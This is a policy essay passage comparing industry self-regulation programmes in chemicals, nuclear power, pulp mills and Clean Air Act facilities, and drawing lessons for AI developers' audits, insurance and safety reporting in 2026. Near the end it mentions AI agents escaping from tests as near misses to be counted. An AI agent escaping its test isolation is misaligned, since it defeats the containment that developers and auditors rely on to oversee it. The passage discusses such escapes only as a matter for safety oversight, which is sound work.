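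*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reports experiments on whether voluntary programmes reduce demand for laws. Voters, environmental activists and government officials were less likely to seek strict regulation when told about even fairly modest programmes, but only if nearly every company in the industry had joined.

A later attempt to repeat this result found a much weaker effect. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) reports no effect across all participants. Among those who passed a check on whether the experiment had worked as intended, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100. The participants were members of the public, however, and a programme may have more influence on the activists and officials who write and promote laws.

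### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 followed through on promises to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of obeying the law.

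These results suggest that pressure can help or hurt depending on when it comes. A company that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once that threat has passed, whereas regular inspections give it a continuing reason to keep the promise. The finding about poor records is more discouraging, because the companies that most need to improve seem least likely to do so through self-regulation. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement.

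The study was about obeying the law, not doing more than it requires. Facilities also chose whether to make the promise, so those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not see. But the study's finding about inspections fits what happened in the chemical and nuclear industries.

### Conditions that recur

| | Who checked | What happened to laggards | Shared reputation | Result |
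|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | Companies themselves | Gentle pressure and offers of help | Strong | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| Nuclear plants after 1979 | INPO teams and the NRC | Pressure from peers, insurers and the regulator | Strong | Large improvement, but from several possible causes |
| Pulp mills, 1998–1999 | Regulators, with activists also watching some mills | Bad publicity, boycotts or tighter permits | Partial | Pollution well below legal limits |
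| Clean Air Act facilities, 1993–2003 | Regulators, some much more than others | Legal penalties | Not studied | More promises kept under close inspection |

The clearest differences between the nuclear programme and Responsible Care are independent inspection and consequences for poor performers. King reaches a similar conclusion in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He writes that effective programmes discipline members through the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners, judge compliance clearly and impartially, and can change their rules as circumstances change.

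A shared reputation was not enough to make a programme work, since chemical companies had one too. It better explains why an industry starts a programme than whether the programme works. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes mainly in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. In such an industry, a company with a bad record has a particularly strong reason to join and benefit from its competitors' better reputations. An industry can also repair its reputation through advertising without becoming safer.

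All these industries, including chemicals, faced the threat of regulation, so the threat does not guarantee success either. It seems to work best when a regulator can act against one careless company, as the NRC could. A general threat of new laws affects careful and careless companies alike, which tempts each company to leave the precautions to others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies this free riding as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation.

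### How the AI industry compares in 2026

AI developers are only beginning to accept regular independent inspection, mainly through the audits they promised in the White House accord. INPO inspects plants partly with staff from other plants, a practice that would be harder to copy because AI developers compete fiercely and would worry about revealing secrets. They could still lend experts to an independent body that inspected only areas where competitors have little to gain from seeing one another's methods, such as test isolation and model-weight security.

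The AI industry also lacks a good way to put pressure on laggards. A developer that left the accord could keep selling its models, whereas a nuclear company that left INPO could lose its coverage from the industry's own insurer. Compulsory insurance for AI developers could create similar pressure. Large customers could also create it without a new law if each decided on its own not to buy from developers that fail an independent audit. This would carry less antitrust risk than an agreement among developers to punish a competitor.

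AI companies share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But customers can tell ChatGPT from its competitors more easily than most Americans could tell one chemical company from another. A careful developer therefore has more to gain from its own good record, but less reason to help a careless competitor improve.

The threat of regulation is stronger than in 2023, now that states have sued OpenAI and the EU has begun to enforce its rules. But Short and Toffel's results suggest that frequent inspection matters as much as severe penalties, and the EU has few evaluators to do the inspections.

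AI companies may also want to forestall laws. Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that a programme that included nearly every large developer could do this even with modest requirements. Outsiders can partly judge a company's motives by its lobbying. A company that supports a law requiring its own precautions, as OpenAI did when it asked California to strengthen SB 53, is less likely to be using those precautions to avoid regulation. But a large company may also support a law because smaller competitors would find it harder to comply.

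Other industries' experience is a less reliable guide where AI differs from them. AI has only a few leading developers, which makes each one easier to watch. But members of a joint programme may hesitate to expel one, because that would leave a large part of the industry outside the programme.

AI also changes much faster than pulp mills did. Mills often waited to install new equipment until they were rebuilding anyway, and an inspector's knowledge of a mill stayed useful for years. An audit of an AI model may be out of date within months. Auditors could focus on lasting procedures, such as how a developer isolates its tests, but Responsible Care shows that companies can adopt procedures without achieving much. Auditors therefore also need to measure results, for instance by planting fake alerts.

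Results are harder to measure for AI than for pollution. King and Lenox had ten years of annual emissions data, while serious AI accidents are rare and developers do not report them in a standard way. Suppose the leading developers average one serious accident a year between them and a joint safety programme halves that rate. Over four years, they would expect two accidents instead of four. But even if the programme had no effect, there would be about a 24% chance of two or fewer accidents, so a total that low would be weak evidence that the programme worked.

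Near misses are more common than accidents, so they would provide evidence sooner. Developers could publish yearly counts of events such as agents escaping from tests, using the same definitions and stating how many tests they ran. Outsiders would need to check the counts, because a developer that looked harder for near misses would find more of them and could appear more dangerous than a careless competitor. King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care would have the same problem if members reported their emissions more accurately than non-members.

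People living near a pulp mill can smell it and see what it puts in the river. Harm from AI is often harder to trace, so developers face less of the local pressure that seems to have made some mills cleaner. A hospital that uses AI to sort referrals faces more of this pressure because it depends on the trust of local patients and doctors, who may notice the system's mistakes. A little-known company that uses AI to screen job applicants is more like a small trucking firm, and public pressure alone will probably not make it careful.
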